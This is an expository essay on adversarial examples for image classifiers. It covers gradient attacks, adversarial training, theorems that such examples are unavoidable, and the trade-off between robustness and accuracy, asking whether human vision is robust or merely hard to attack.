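# Do Human Brains Lack Adversarial Examples, or Are They Only Hard to Attack?

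## What an adversarial example is, and what it would mean for a brain to have one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation, within a stated limit, so that a system misjudges what it previously judged correctly. In the standard case, a neural network, a program that learns to sort pictures by adjusting millions of internal numbers, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the network labels the result a gibbon. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that a change computed on one network could fool another trained on different pictures.

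People who look at the altered photograph still see a panda. One explanation is that human vision is robust in a way that machine vision is not. The other is that the attack needs information nobody can extract from a brain, so nobody has run it on one. Choosing between them requires knowing how the attack works, how small its changes are, and what counts as an error when the target is a person.

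### One attack on an image classifier

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a "grey level" below, and researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. The network turns the list into a score for each category. During training, an algorithm computes a loss, which is high when the correct category gets a low score, and calculates how a small change to each internal parameter would raise or lower that loss. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has one number for every pixel value.

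Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the loss function and η the attacker's change to the image. The attacker changes every pixel value by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

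Such a small change works because the input has so many values. Take a single unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and let m be the average size of a weight. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn. With 150,528 inputs and ε at 0.007, that is more than a thousand times m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the total by only about three times m. A system can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be vulnerable to a calculated change, so evidence that people tolerate random noise does not show that they would resist a calculated change.

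The one-step method is quick but crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it does not look for the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent, the usual stronger attack, takes many small steps. After each step, the attacker pulls the image back inside the permitted limit and computes a new gradient. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used between 200 and 2,000 steps per image.

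### How small is small

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the limit on the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. Researchers who compare networks on the public RobustBench leaderboard mostly use fixed budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 (four grey levels) for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten categories.

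ℓ2 budgets are harder to picture. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, an ℓ2 budget of 3 comes to about 2 grey levels per value, and a budget of 30 to about 20. The attacker may also concentrate the change. Turning one pixel from black to white moves three values by 1 each and costs √3, or 1.73. A budget of 3 therefore pays for three such pixels. A budget of 30 pays for three hundred, a patch about 17 pixels square, or 0.6% of the picture.

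For comparison, the largest possible ℓ2 distance between two images of this size is about 388, and Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. They estimated that people still recognise objects after random changes of up to 30. Much of the argument about human vision concerns calculated changes of that size or smaller.

### Defence, access and measured robustness

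The main defence is adversarial training: attack the network while it learns, and train it on the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change δ within the budget that most increases the loss L (another name for the cost). The outer minimum is the training, which searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. A robust network is one that has been made less sensitive to small changes, usually by this kind of training, and a standard network is one trained without it. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a standard network for handwritten digits, it misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Adversarial training reduced that to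 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%.

How robust a network looks also depends on what the attacker has access to. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and can compute gradients. In a query attack, the attacker sees only the system's answers to chosen inputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on another system and hopes it also works on the target. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. Someone who could run only the transfer attacks would have overestimated its robustness. Every test on humans so far has the same limitation, because nobody can obtain gradients from a human visual cortex.

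But transfer attacks can be strong. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reproduces results from Liu and colleagues, who computed changes on four networks at once and tried them on a fifth. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0% and 6%.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a system still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. For networks this usually means AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust ImageNet network with 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Any such figure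 is an upper bound, because a better attack might find changes that the existing ones miss. Any figure for people is also an upper bound, and a looser one, because the attacks on people are weaker.

### What counts as a human error

Human judgment determines whether a machine has misclassified a picture. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, defines a "ground truth" function that represents how a human would classify a picture. An altered picture is an adversarial example if the change is within the limit, the ground truth label stays the same, and the classifier gets the original right but the altered one wrong. This definition fails when the classifier is a person, because her answer would also be the ground truth and so could never be wrong.

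Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues ran into this problem before they could test anyone for *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They define an adversarial example as an input that causes a *mistake*, regardless of how humans answer. Goodfellow, who coined the term, agrees. He says human labels may be the best approximation to the truth about a picture, but people get pictures wrong too.

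The right answer then has to come from something else, which could be the physical scene in front of the camera, the same person's judgment when she takes her time, or the judgment of other people. One of Elsayed and colleagues' pictures shows why the choice matters. They altered a photograph of a spider so that networks would label it a snake, allowing changes of up to 32 grey levels, and showed it for about a fifteenth of a second. In a recorded talk, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) says that about 70% of viewers took it for a snake, though nobody given time to look would. The table compares that result with two hypothetical ones for the same picture.

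| What happens with the altered spider | Judged by the scene | Judged by her own unhurried answer | Judged by other people's unhurried answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says "snake" after a glance; on a longer look she and everyone else see a spider | error | error | error |
| She says "snake" however long she looks; everyone else sees a spider | error | no error | error |
| Everyone says "snake" however long they look | error | no error | no error |

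Comparing a viewer's hurried answer with her own unhurried one can reveal only errors caused by haste. Comparing it with other people's answers can also reveal a weakness peculiar to one person, the kind that the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 might exist, but not a flaw that all human vision shares. Those other people must be unhurried too. If hurried viewers had set the standard for the spider image, "snake" would have counted as correct and the 30% who saw a spider would have counted as wrong. People also don't always agree with each other. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, which used deliberately ambiguous images, the majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time.

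The scene seems the firmest standard, but it can fail because an altered photograph is no longer a photograph of any real scene. Experimenters mostly use the label of the original photograph as a stand-in for the scene. If an attacker were allowed to alter the photograph enough to paint out a spider and draw a snake, every viewer who reported the snake would be wrong under the scene standard. This is a content change, meaning that the alteration has changed what the image shows, so a new answer is not an error. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) draws the same distinction formally, calling a change "semantic" if it alters the label that an ideal judge would give and "nuisance" if it does not.

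Perturbations within ordinary budgets can change what an image shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered within a budget of 8/255, and estimated from this small study that about 10% no longer fitted their original label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes how to make such images deliberately by changing a handwritten digit slightly. If more than 70% of human judges agree on a new label, the image counts as a different digit, and a network that still gives the old label is wrong.

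The norm of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it changes what an image shows. In Goodfellow's comparison of handwritten digits, one 4 and one 9 are only 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance, while a 4 with random noise added is 4.8 from the clean version but still obviously a 4.

### The rival views as testable claims

Papers often conflate two claims. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks remain far less robust than human vision, "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans". Only the second claim has been measured, and both sides of the dispute can accept it.

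The robust-brain view goes further. On this view, for nearly any ordinary photograph, no change within a budget that defeats standard networks will make a person err, even if the attacker knows every connection in her visual system. If that is true, brains prove that robust vision is possible. Because the claim is that no such change exists, a failed attack supports it only to the extent that the attack was strong. The failure of an attack transferred from a standard network is weak support. An accurate model of one person's visual system would provide much stronger support if it withstood white-box attacks and the changes that came closest to fooling it then failed on the person herself. A repeatable set of small changes that caused errors even when people had time to look would refute the view.

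On the hidden-fragility view, such changes exist for most photographs, and limited access keeps us from finding them. A few repeatable cases would show that they exist, though not that they are common. Defenders of the view can blame every failed attack on lack of access, so it needs a prediction to be testable. A natural prediction is that as attackers' models of a person's vision improve, the budget needed to fool that person should fall towards the budgets that fool networks. If the models kept improving but the budget levelled off well above those that fool networks, that would count against the view. Elsayed and colleagues recognized that their own results were consistent with both views. Unhurried people might resist because they are more robust, or because changes computed on networks without the brain's feedback connections do not carry over to them.

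A third possibility is that every small change that alters a person's answer may be a content change. The spider already rules this out for hurried viewing, at least at 32 grey levels, so the claim has to be about unhurried judgment. If so, the new answer should last, other people should share it, and people who never saw the original should give it too. The table's middle row would count against the claim, as would a person who took back her answer on seeing the original beside the altered copy. The claim risks being circular, because if agreement among viewers defines content, a flaw common to all human vision can never show up as an error. The size of the budget helps somewhat with this problem. If everyone took a spider for a snake after a change of 2 grey levels per value, it would be hard to argue that the picture now shows a snake, but after a change of 20 grey levels that might be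 true.

Any claim about whether humans have adversarial examples therefore has to specify a budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, Gaziv and colleagues found that changes computed on a robust network moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category, while changes computed on a standard network had very little effect. Human answers are therefore not stable under every change of that size, but it is still open to debate whether the new answers are errors or correct reports of altered pictures. The view that brains are robust is still tenable at a budget of 3.

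## Theorems that say adversarial examples are unavoidable, and whether they cover brains

Four papers from 2018 contain theorems that seem to show, without experiments, that human brains must have adversarial examples. The theorems apply to any classifier, meaning any rule that gives each input a label, and a person labeling pictures fits that definition. But whether the theorems cover people also depends on their assumptions about the pictures, the errors and the measure of distance.

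### Why almost every point is close to a large set

A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is the set of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. A classifier that mislabels every point whose first number is negative is wrong on half the surface. The distance from a correctly labelled point to the nearest error is roughly the size of its first number. When n is large, that number is usually tiny, because all n squares add up to only 1. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. In that many dimensions, a typical coordinate is about 0.0026, and only one point in a thousand has a first number above 0.008. The other 99.9% are either mislabelled already or within 0.008 of a point that is. For comparison, two points picked at random are about 1.41 apart.

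Rearranging the errors does not help. By a result called the isoperimetric inequality, no set that covers half the sphere has fewer points close to it than a half-sphere does, however jagged its edge. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, combine this with a standard bound. The share of the sphere within a distance ε of any set covering half of it is at least

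1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Setting this to 99.9% and solving for ε gives √(12.9/(n − 1)). In 150,528 dimensions that is about 0.009, slightly more than the exact answer for a half-sphere. In 20 dimensions it is about 0.82, more than half the typical distance between two points and too large to count as a small change. Mathematicians use the term "concentration of measure" for this crowding of points around every large set.

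### Four theorems and what they assume

Shafahi and colleagues carried the argument over to images. They treat an image as a point in a cube with one axis for each pixel value, running from 0 to 1. Each class of pictures, such as cats, has a probability density over the cube. Let U be the highest value of that density, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a U of 1. The classifier has to label every point in the cube, and the class in question may receive at most half the volume. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

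1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U and ε both at 1, this comes to 99.97%. An ℓ2 change of 1 is smaller than the change needed to turn a single pixel from black to white. The same formula holds for ℓ∞ budgets, but it is nearly useless there because at 8/255 it gives a probability below zero. A tighter version helps only when the class receives a very small share of the cube.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied classifiers that rarely err. The task was to tell which of two concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, a point lies on. A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions classified 20 million new points without a mistake. They then ran a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere, so any point the network misclassified was a true error. It found errors at an average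 distance of 0.18 from random points on that sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points there were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem sets an upper limit on the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, for any classifier that makes errors. If the classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, that distance is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles it. The theorem doesn't limit a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network to a perfect solution with unlimited data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018)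 describes a method that should come close to one with a modest amount of data.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, needed no assumption about errors, but they made a strong one about where pictures come from. They suppose that a generator turns d random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture. The generator is smooth. In the simplest case, this means that moving the list of random numbers by one unit moves the picture by at most L. If no class makes up more than half of all pictures, the share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

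1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. If the pictures are on the same scale as the random numbers they are generated from, a typical picture is at an ℓ2 distance of √d from the origin. With L = 1, a change of 2L is 2% of that distance when d is 10,000, 20% when d is 100, and about 45% when d is 20.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers share most of these changes if they seldom disagree. If a person and a network disagreed on 5% of pictures, then under the same assumptions at least 73% of pictures would each have a change of size 2L that altered both answers.

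The most general theorem, from Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody's *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), applies to any distribution of inputs and any distance metric for which concentration of measure holds. For a distance b, they define α(b) as the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. If a classifier errs on more than a share α(b) of inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

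The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that fewer than half of all inputs lay within b of an error, and call the rest "safe". Safe inputs would then make up more than half of the total, so all but a share α(b) of inputs would lie within b of a safe one. Errors make up more than that share, so at least one error would lie within b of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of "safe". At least half of all inputs therefore lie within b of an error. Applying the definition of α again to that half shows that a slightly larger perturbation is enough to turn nearly all the other inputs into errors too.

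For example, suppose that an input has 150,528 values that vary independently, and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. An attacker who can set values freely then needs to change fewer than 1,200 of them, under 1%, to cause an error on 99% of inputs. This shows only that such changes exist, and finding them could still be impractical. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that when the values are independent, an attack can find such changes in a feasible (polynomial) time.

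### How human vision fits the assumptions

The theorems differ in what they count as an adversarial example. Those of Shafahi and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues count any change of label, even when the picture's content has changed and the new label is correct. They would therefore hold even for a judge who never erred, because they show only that most pictures of one class lie near the border of another. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out this problem with definitions that compare the new answer with the old label. Their own theorem and the theorem about the two spheres count only true errors, but both require the classifier to make some errors on unaltered inputs. People meet that condition, since they misread some photographs.

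The assumptions about how pictures are distributed fit much less well. Pictures drawn evenly from a sphere, or with pixel values that vary independently, look like television static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube. Papers in this field often call such data "concentrated" too, but "localised" is clearer, because packing a class into a small region helps a classifier, while concentration of measure hurts it.

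Even slight localisation voids the guarantee for the cube. Suppose a class consisted of all static pictures with no value above 245 on the scale from 0 to 255. At 224 by 224 pixels, U would be so large that the formula would guarantee nothing at an ℓ2 budget of 30. But those pictures would be no safer than before, because the theorem also applies to the slightly smaller cube they fill. So the guarantee's failure for photographs does not show that photographs are safe. A class's position within its region also matters. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that if natural pictures all lie near the centre of their region, far from any boundary, arguments of this kind cannot explain why small changes fool networks.

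People can also answer "neither". A classifier that has to label every point in the cube must divide the static among cats, dogs and so on, whereas a person can reject nearly all of it. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a "don't know" answer could keep the labelled regions small and so avoid their guarantee. This option makes it harder to turn a cat into a dog, but it does less to stop an attacker from pushing a cat picture into "don't know". If a tiny change made a person stop seeing an obvious cat, that would be an error too, even if she did not report a dog.

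Another weak point is that pixel distance doesn't reliably measure how visible a change is. A change that is small in ℓ2 can be conspicuous, like one white pixel on a black wall. Fawzi and colleagues note that they bound the norm of a change, not its visibility, and they leave perceptual measures as an open problem. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem could use a distance based on human perception, but somebody would have to show that photographs have concentration of measure under it. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave that question to future work even for ordinary pixel distance.

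Of these papers, the one by Fawzi and colleagues draws the most explicit conclusion about people. Either small changes to natural pictures would alter human answers too, or no smooth generator with many random inputs can describe those pictures. The theorem alone does not show which is true. But if a few dozen numbers were enough to describe the variation among photographs, the limit would be loose, as the figure of 45% for d = 20 shows.

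That limit concerns changes that turn one natural picture into another, but an attacker can also make changes that produce unnatural pictures. Fawzi and colleagues therefore describe a classifier that first finds the natural picture nearest to its input and then labels it. They prove that if this classifier resists natural changes up to a given size, it resists arbitrary changes up to at least half that size. A robust classifier could therefore exist if natural pictures vary in few enough ways, but this does not establish whether the brain is one.

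### How much robustness real images allow

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) argues in the other direction, assuming that a robust classifier exists and proving that at least one class must then be localised. A picture is safe only if every point within ε of it gets the same label. If all pictures fit inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the safe part of a class can fill at most a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball. For ε = 0.01 and n = 150,528, that share is about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷. If people classify photographs robustly, then most photographs of at least one category must fit into a region about that small.

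Localising each class in a small region is necessary to avoid adversarial examples but may not be enough, because two small regions can still touch. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews these theorems and cites a result that adversarial examples are no longer inevitable once the classes are sufficiently localised. In practice, the question is how robust classification of real pictures can be.

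One way to estimate this is to find how far a classifier's errors could be from most pictures. A classifier that erred only in a region holding 1% of the pictures, far from most of the others, would be robust despite its 1% error rate. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several methods that estimate a dataset's limit this way, by calculating its concentration. Gilmer and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by cutting off 1% of the digits along the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to that region was 6.59, more than twice the 2.83 between a 4 and a 9 in Goodfellow's comparison. A standard network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the digits allow far more robustness than that network had.

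Real pictures also allow far less robustness. Gilmer and colleagues made a second cut, along a direction in which digits hardly vary. It contained only 0.01% of the digits, yet the average distance to it was 0.084. A low error rate on real pictures is therefore compatible with both great robustness and extreme fragility, and we can learn little about how far away people's nearest errors are from how often they misread photographs.

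Fawzi and colleagues estimated limits on robustness for colour photographs, using an image generator with 100 random inputs as a stand-in for the true distribution. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that for any classifier, changes of 10% of a picture's length (treating the picture as a vector of pixel values) can alter the label of at least a quarter of pictures. Changes of 0.2% were enough to fool the adversarially trained network they tested, so the limit allows a system about 50 times as robust. The estimate depends on how well the generator matches the true distribution, and they suspect that the true limit is lower.

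More pixels do not necessarily make a classifier easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, leaves the limit on robustness unchanged in proportion to the size of the image, however many dimensions it adds. They then compared networks for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with networks for CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). The networks for photographs were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

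### The images that networks accept as cats

Salvatore and colleagues argued in March 2026 that adversarial examples arise from the variety of inputs that a network accepts as members of a class, rather than from the number of pixels or the variety of natural pictures. They call the set of accepted inputs the network's perceptual manifold. For CIFAR-10, the manifold for a class contains every possible image to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 90%. If the manifold for "cat" spreads through nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog will be close to it, and a small change will make the network classify the dog as a cat.

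To sample the set, they start from random static and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat" until it passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the results in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 3,072 if a set of CIFAR-10 images varies equally in every direction. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be closer together when the set has more dimensions. For networks, this estimate gives only a lower bound, because measuring a set with very many dimensions would require impossibly many samples.

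| Set of images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that a standard network accepts | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images that the most robust networks accept | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Larger photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
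| Images that CLIP accepts for one description | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Salvatore and colleagues' main illustration compares 3,060 dimensions for the network with about 20 for natural images, but those figures come from different measures. One measure gives 3,060 for the network and 10 for images, while the other gives at least 500 and about 20. The network's figure is much larger on both. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, shows the same pattern, and the set of images it matched to a string of random letters was about as large as the set it matched to a real description. The samples from CLIP and from standard networks look like static to people.

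A high dimension does not by itself put a set close to everything. The participation ratio measures the shape of a set and ignores its size, so a tiny ball around a single picture scores the full 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues deal with size in a simplified model, where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

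(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in directions that the ellipsoid lacks, and it shrinks steadily as d rises. The second is the distance left over in the directions it has, and it disappears if the ellipsoid is wide enough. In their simulations with D at 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512.

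That is a large drop, but the remaining distance is still larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it only 1.74. The model illustrates the mechanism but doesn't account for how easily standard networks fail. Measurements on real networks are better evidence. There, the squared distance ranged from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets to nearly zero for the highest. Distances were slightly shorter when starting from photographs instead of static.

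Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy accepted lower-dimensional sets of images, and those sets lay further from a random image. The trend was uneven. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the sets still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and samples from them looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only in the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

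These are correlations. Nobody lowered the dimension of a network's set directly to see whether the network became more robust, and adversarial training might produce both effects independently. Some of the fall in dimension could also come from using a fixed confidence threshold. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, while standard ones often exceed 95%. A threshold of 90% therefore selects images with unusually high confidence for a robust network but ordinary confidence for a standard one.

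### Do people accept a full-dimensional set too?

If someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a cat, people still see a cat. Noise can move the picture in any of its 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people accept as cats has some thickness in every direction and is also full-dimensional in the strict geometric sense. Salvatore and colleagues do not address this objection. They based their human measurements only on photographs in datasets and did not ask anyone what other images they would accept.

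The objection matters more for some measures than for others. For one photograph with every possible pattern of faint noise, the participation ratio is 3,072, higher than for the standard network. For many photographs with noise added to each, it barely changes, because the differences between photographs are much larger than the noise. In Gaziv and colleagues' figures for larger images, the typical ℓ2 distance between two photographs is about 130, and people tolerate random changes of 30. By a rough calculation, adding that much noise to every photograph would raise a participation ratio of 20 to only about 24. The objection matters more for the nearest-neighbour estimate, which could rise steeply if the sample included several noisy copies of each photograph.

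The ellipsoid model also suggests that a set with this kind of thickness can be full-dimensional yet too thin in most directions to come near all other images. Noise of 30 in a 224 by 224 image is equivalent to about 4.3 in a CIFAR-10 image. Putting d = 3,072 and R = 4.3 into the formula gives a squared distance of about 336 from a random image, which is still far. The faint-noise objection therefore refutes the claim that the images people accept form a low-dimensional set, but those images may still fill far less of image space than the images a network accepts.

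A bigger problem is that Salvatore and colleagues sampled images differently for networks and people. For networks, they searched all of image space for any image the network would assign to the class. For people, they used existing photographs. If they had also used only existing photographs for the networks, taking those that a network confidently labels "cat", the participation ratio would also have been near 10, because people and networks label largely the same photographs "cat".

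Evidence also suggests that photographs understate the range of images people accept as belonging to a category. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to attack photographs and showed that most have an image within an ℓ2 distance of 30 that people put in a different category. Other photographs are typically much farther away. Estimating the size of the human set would require searching for such images using people's answers, as Salvatore and colleagues searched using the networks' gradients.

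## Whether robustness costs accuracy, and what human accuracy shows

Even if a robust image classifier exists, it might be less accurate than a fragile one on unaltered photographs. Human vision looks like a counterexample to any such trade-off because it seems both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents human vision as proof that classifiers can have high robust accuracy. Whether that argument works depends on what causes the trade-off and how accurate people are.

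### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Every input has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

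An attacker allowed to change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The weak features then look as they would under the opposite label. The strong feature is always near +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

Let p be the reliability of the strong feature, and let δ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues proved that its robust accuracy is at most

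δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, this is 19%. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of unaltered inputs, and only the weak features point to the right label there. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. An attacker can alter the other 95% of inputs so that the weak features point to the wrong label while the strong feature still points to the right one. The classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from natural conflicts, so it again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the 95% correctly, or 19% of all inputs.

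The limit rises quickly as accuracy falls. At 96% accuracy the limit is 76%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More training data would not raise the limit, because it holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

Trained networks show a similar pattern, though its size varies. When Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. On handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 29% to 95% and clean accuracy did not fall. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. By one of its fitted curves, fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes a change about half as large as fooling one with 70% accuracy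 does.

### Do photographs of different things lie far apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image datasets are unlike this task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each picture and the nearest picture with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair was 0.212 apart, or 54 grey levels, and every test picture was at least 56 grey levels from any training picture of another class. The usual attack budget is 8 grey levels. Three other datasets also had gaps of more than twice the usual budget, after they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

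They then proved that such a gap is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Their rule, much like the one Fawzi and colleagues described, gives any input the label of the nearest possible picture. If pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a cat picture changed by less than r is still nearest to a cat picture, so its label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 grey levels. The rule requires knowing every possible picture in every class, so the proof shows that such a classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to build one.

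Both theorems can be true because they apply to different kinds of data. In the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes overlap, so the same input can occur with either label, but with different odds. Yang and colleagues assume in their proof that the classes never overlap. Classes of photographs may or may not overlap.

The measured distances can't settle which, because a sample can have wide gaps even when the classes overlap. If someone drew 50,000 inputs from the overlapping task, with the values of d and η above, the closest two with opposite labels would by a rough calculation be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attacker's budget. The ℓ∞ distance is large whenever a single feature differs a lot, and among 10,000 features one nearly always does. The classes would therefore look well separated even though the trade-off provably holds for this task. Yang and colleagues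 acknowledge that their distances describe samples, not the underlying distribution. They reply that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, but by the same rough calculation none would turn up in a sample from the overlapping task either.

Their evidence about training is stronger. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted a ten-step attack on about 93% of its training pictures but only 44% of test pictures, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new pictures. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust accuracy of their most robust method from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly raised its clean accuracy. At least some of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the training methods.

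Better methods may still not be enough. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A learner can easily find a perfectly accurate classifier for each task, because a single coordinate always gives the label. But a robust classifier cannot rely on that coordinate, and a learner may be unable to find such a classifier from examples even though one exists.

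### Robust accuracy since 2018

If training methods are partly at fault, improving them should raise clean and robust accuracy together, and both have risen on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first two rows below come from a late-2020 copy of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
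| Leading network in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
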